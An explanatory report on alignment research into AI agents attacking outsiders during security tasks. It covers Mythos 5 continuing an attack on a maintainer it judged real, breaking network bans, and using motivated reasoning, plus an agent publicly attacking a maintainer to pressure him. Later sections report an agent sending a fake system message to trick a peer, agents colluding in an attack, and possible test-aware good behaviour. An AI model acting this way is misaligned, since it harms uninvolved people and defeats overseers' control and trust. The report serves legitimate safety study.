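XenoSpectrum also describes an error in some versions of the task, where the instructions prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to use that network anyway in 7 of 10 such runs. Because the model could not obey all the instructions, these runs mainly show that it usually pursued the goal at the expense of the restriction.

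### Telling the model that the target is real

During the attack, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, the incident would be much less relevant to whether it cared about people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore tested at the institute whether the model had made this mistake.

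Models on long tasks periodically replace their record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and added as many as 16 pieces of information, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the outside world. In separate runs, they asked the model whether an attack would be within its task and whether it would harm anyone.

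With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

Facts about the maintainer affected what the model said without changing its actions. Similarly, the wood-gathering agent can know that its neighbour is asleep inside the shelter and still pull the shelter down. The ban, however, greatly reduced attacks. An ideal reward maximiser would have ignored a ban that carried no penalty, so Mythos 5 was not simply maximising its chance of finishing the task. Because there were only 25 runs, the true rate of attacks under the ban could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

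The replays also began after the model had planned the attack, and the summary still described that plan alongside the new information. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early made attacks less likely, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. The same 16 facts might have mattered more if the model had learned them before it chose a target.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

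### Excuses

Järviniemi and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning. In the runs where a model attacked, it gave any thought to harming real people 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model.

When models did discuss whether the maintainer was real, they often reasoned badly. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file wasn't evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and looked for them in the models' answers. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, and every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

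Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish its task acceptably. If it had merely been bad at judging evidence, some of its mistakes should have led to conclusions that hindered the task. It was also more capable than some Anthropic models that made fewer of these mistakes.

This complicates the comparison with the wood-gathering agent, which gives the neighbour's loss no weight in its choice. A model that convinces itself nobody will be hurt behaves as though harm to a real person would be a reason to stop. It may have learned some concern for people, but too little to outweigh the task. Or it may have learned only that this kind of reasoning tends to accompany acceptable work. The attacks continued after 16 corrections, which suggests that any concern was weak. Neither explanation is needed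 for the runs in which the model never mentioned harm.

### One hundred more scenarios

A single incident might have been a fluke, so the institute built 100 simulated security tasks in which a model could be tempted to attack an outsider. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each of eight models went as far as trying to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it gave in the runs where it stopped short:

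| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
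| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have an attack rate of zero. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. Like the wood-gathering agent in front of a brick shelter, GPT-5.5 might attack more often if it became more capable or if the target were easier. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

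Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training as a possible reason, but the institute cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the later models did so much more often. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could still harm maintainers in real use, and these results alone don't show how much of the improvement would last outside the laboratory.

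The figure for GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly stated that the results it was getting were made up. It may have attacked because it believed nobody could be hurt, though the attacks still went beyond its instructions.

None of these experiments shows which training reward caused the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured finishing tasks, but they call their evidence relatively indirect because they lack details of how the companies trained the models. The experiments in which a version of o3 kept or broke its promises depending on what it believed about the grader make this suspicion more plausible. The security tests show only that a model instructed to pursue a goal can treat an uninvolved person as an obstacle or a tool, even when it would say, if asked, that the person is real.

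At least one similar case has occurred outside a test. Anthropic (2026) reports that the human maintainer of a widely used software library rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The maintainer's distress was useful to the agent as pressure. In that respect, the case is closer to the coffee robot than to the wood-gathering agent, whose neighbour suffers only as a by-product.

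### Helping other models at a cost

An agent that cared only about its score would give up nothing for another agent unless it expected something in return. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether language models behave this way by placing five of them in seven settings where each could help or protect another AI agent. They define welfare regard as a tendency to care, for the other party's sake, whether one's own conduct leaves it better or worse off, which is close to the opposite of substantive self-interest.

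In the setting most like the wood example, the model has computing jobs to finish before a deadline, and the shared queue has just enough capacity for them. A second agent then arrives that can make no progress unless the first gives up some of its places. Some of the models gave up places, although this put their own instructed goal at risk. Grok 4.3 did so most often, followed by GPT-5.5, and the five models' rates were within 17 percentage points of each other.

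Under a strict reading of the instruction, each place in the queue is worth a log, so an agent that gives a place away is not maximising its harvest. Claude Opus 4.8 also helped more when it had to give up less to do so and when the other agent expressed more distress, as an agent with a caring coefficient would.

Other results fit a fixed coefficient less well. Claude and Gemini showed more regard for models of their own family than for others, while Grok showed less for its own. The difference was as much as 13 percentage points when averaged across settings. Behavior also varied by role. Across Claude, Gemini and GPT, the models comforted a distressed agent 43% of the time when they were its manager, but supported a struggling peer only 14% of the time.

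The models' concern for others also varied with the purpose of the work. When a user asked for an experiment that put another model in an impossible situation, the models added protections, such as a way for the subject to leave, in 43% of cases if the user was merely curious, 33% if the aim was to measure emotional instability, and 3% if it was to measure reward hacking. A useful experiment is worth more than idle curiosity, which might justify some of the difference. But the models also added more protections when the user described the same kind of work as research on AI welfare, which suggests that they responded partly to the wording.

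Cassel and colleagues claim only that the models appear to take others' welfare into account. A model might share the queue because it expects to benefit from cooperating, or because polite colleagues share in the text it learned from. The motive would matter if sharing meant giving up more or if nobody was watching, but it makes no difference to the agent waiting in the queue.

The experiment also produced some evidence for the opposing view. When a model refused to give up its places, the waiting agent occasionally tried to trick it. One Gemini agent sent a fake system message saying that the exercise was over and that the other agent should cancel its jobs as a final step. The targeted models usually recognised the trick. Like Mythos 5, the waiting agent had been given a goal, met an obstacle and resorted to deception.

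All the recipients in this study were AI agents, so it gives no direct evidence about how the models treat people. Kindness to other models can also harm people, as when software agents did each other favours that broke absent teams' services. Cassel and colleagues point to a recent attack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents worked together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that agents had joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers". Some sacrificed their own task scores to test techniques for the others.

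Those agents were not selfish in the ordinary sense, since they gave up points for somebody else's benefit, but they did so as part of an attack. Cassel and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the agents cared about one another. They may have regarded the whole group as a single self, in which case giving up points for a peer would have been closer to self-interest than sacrifice.
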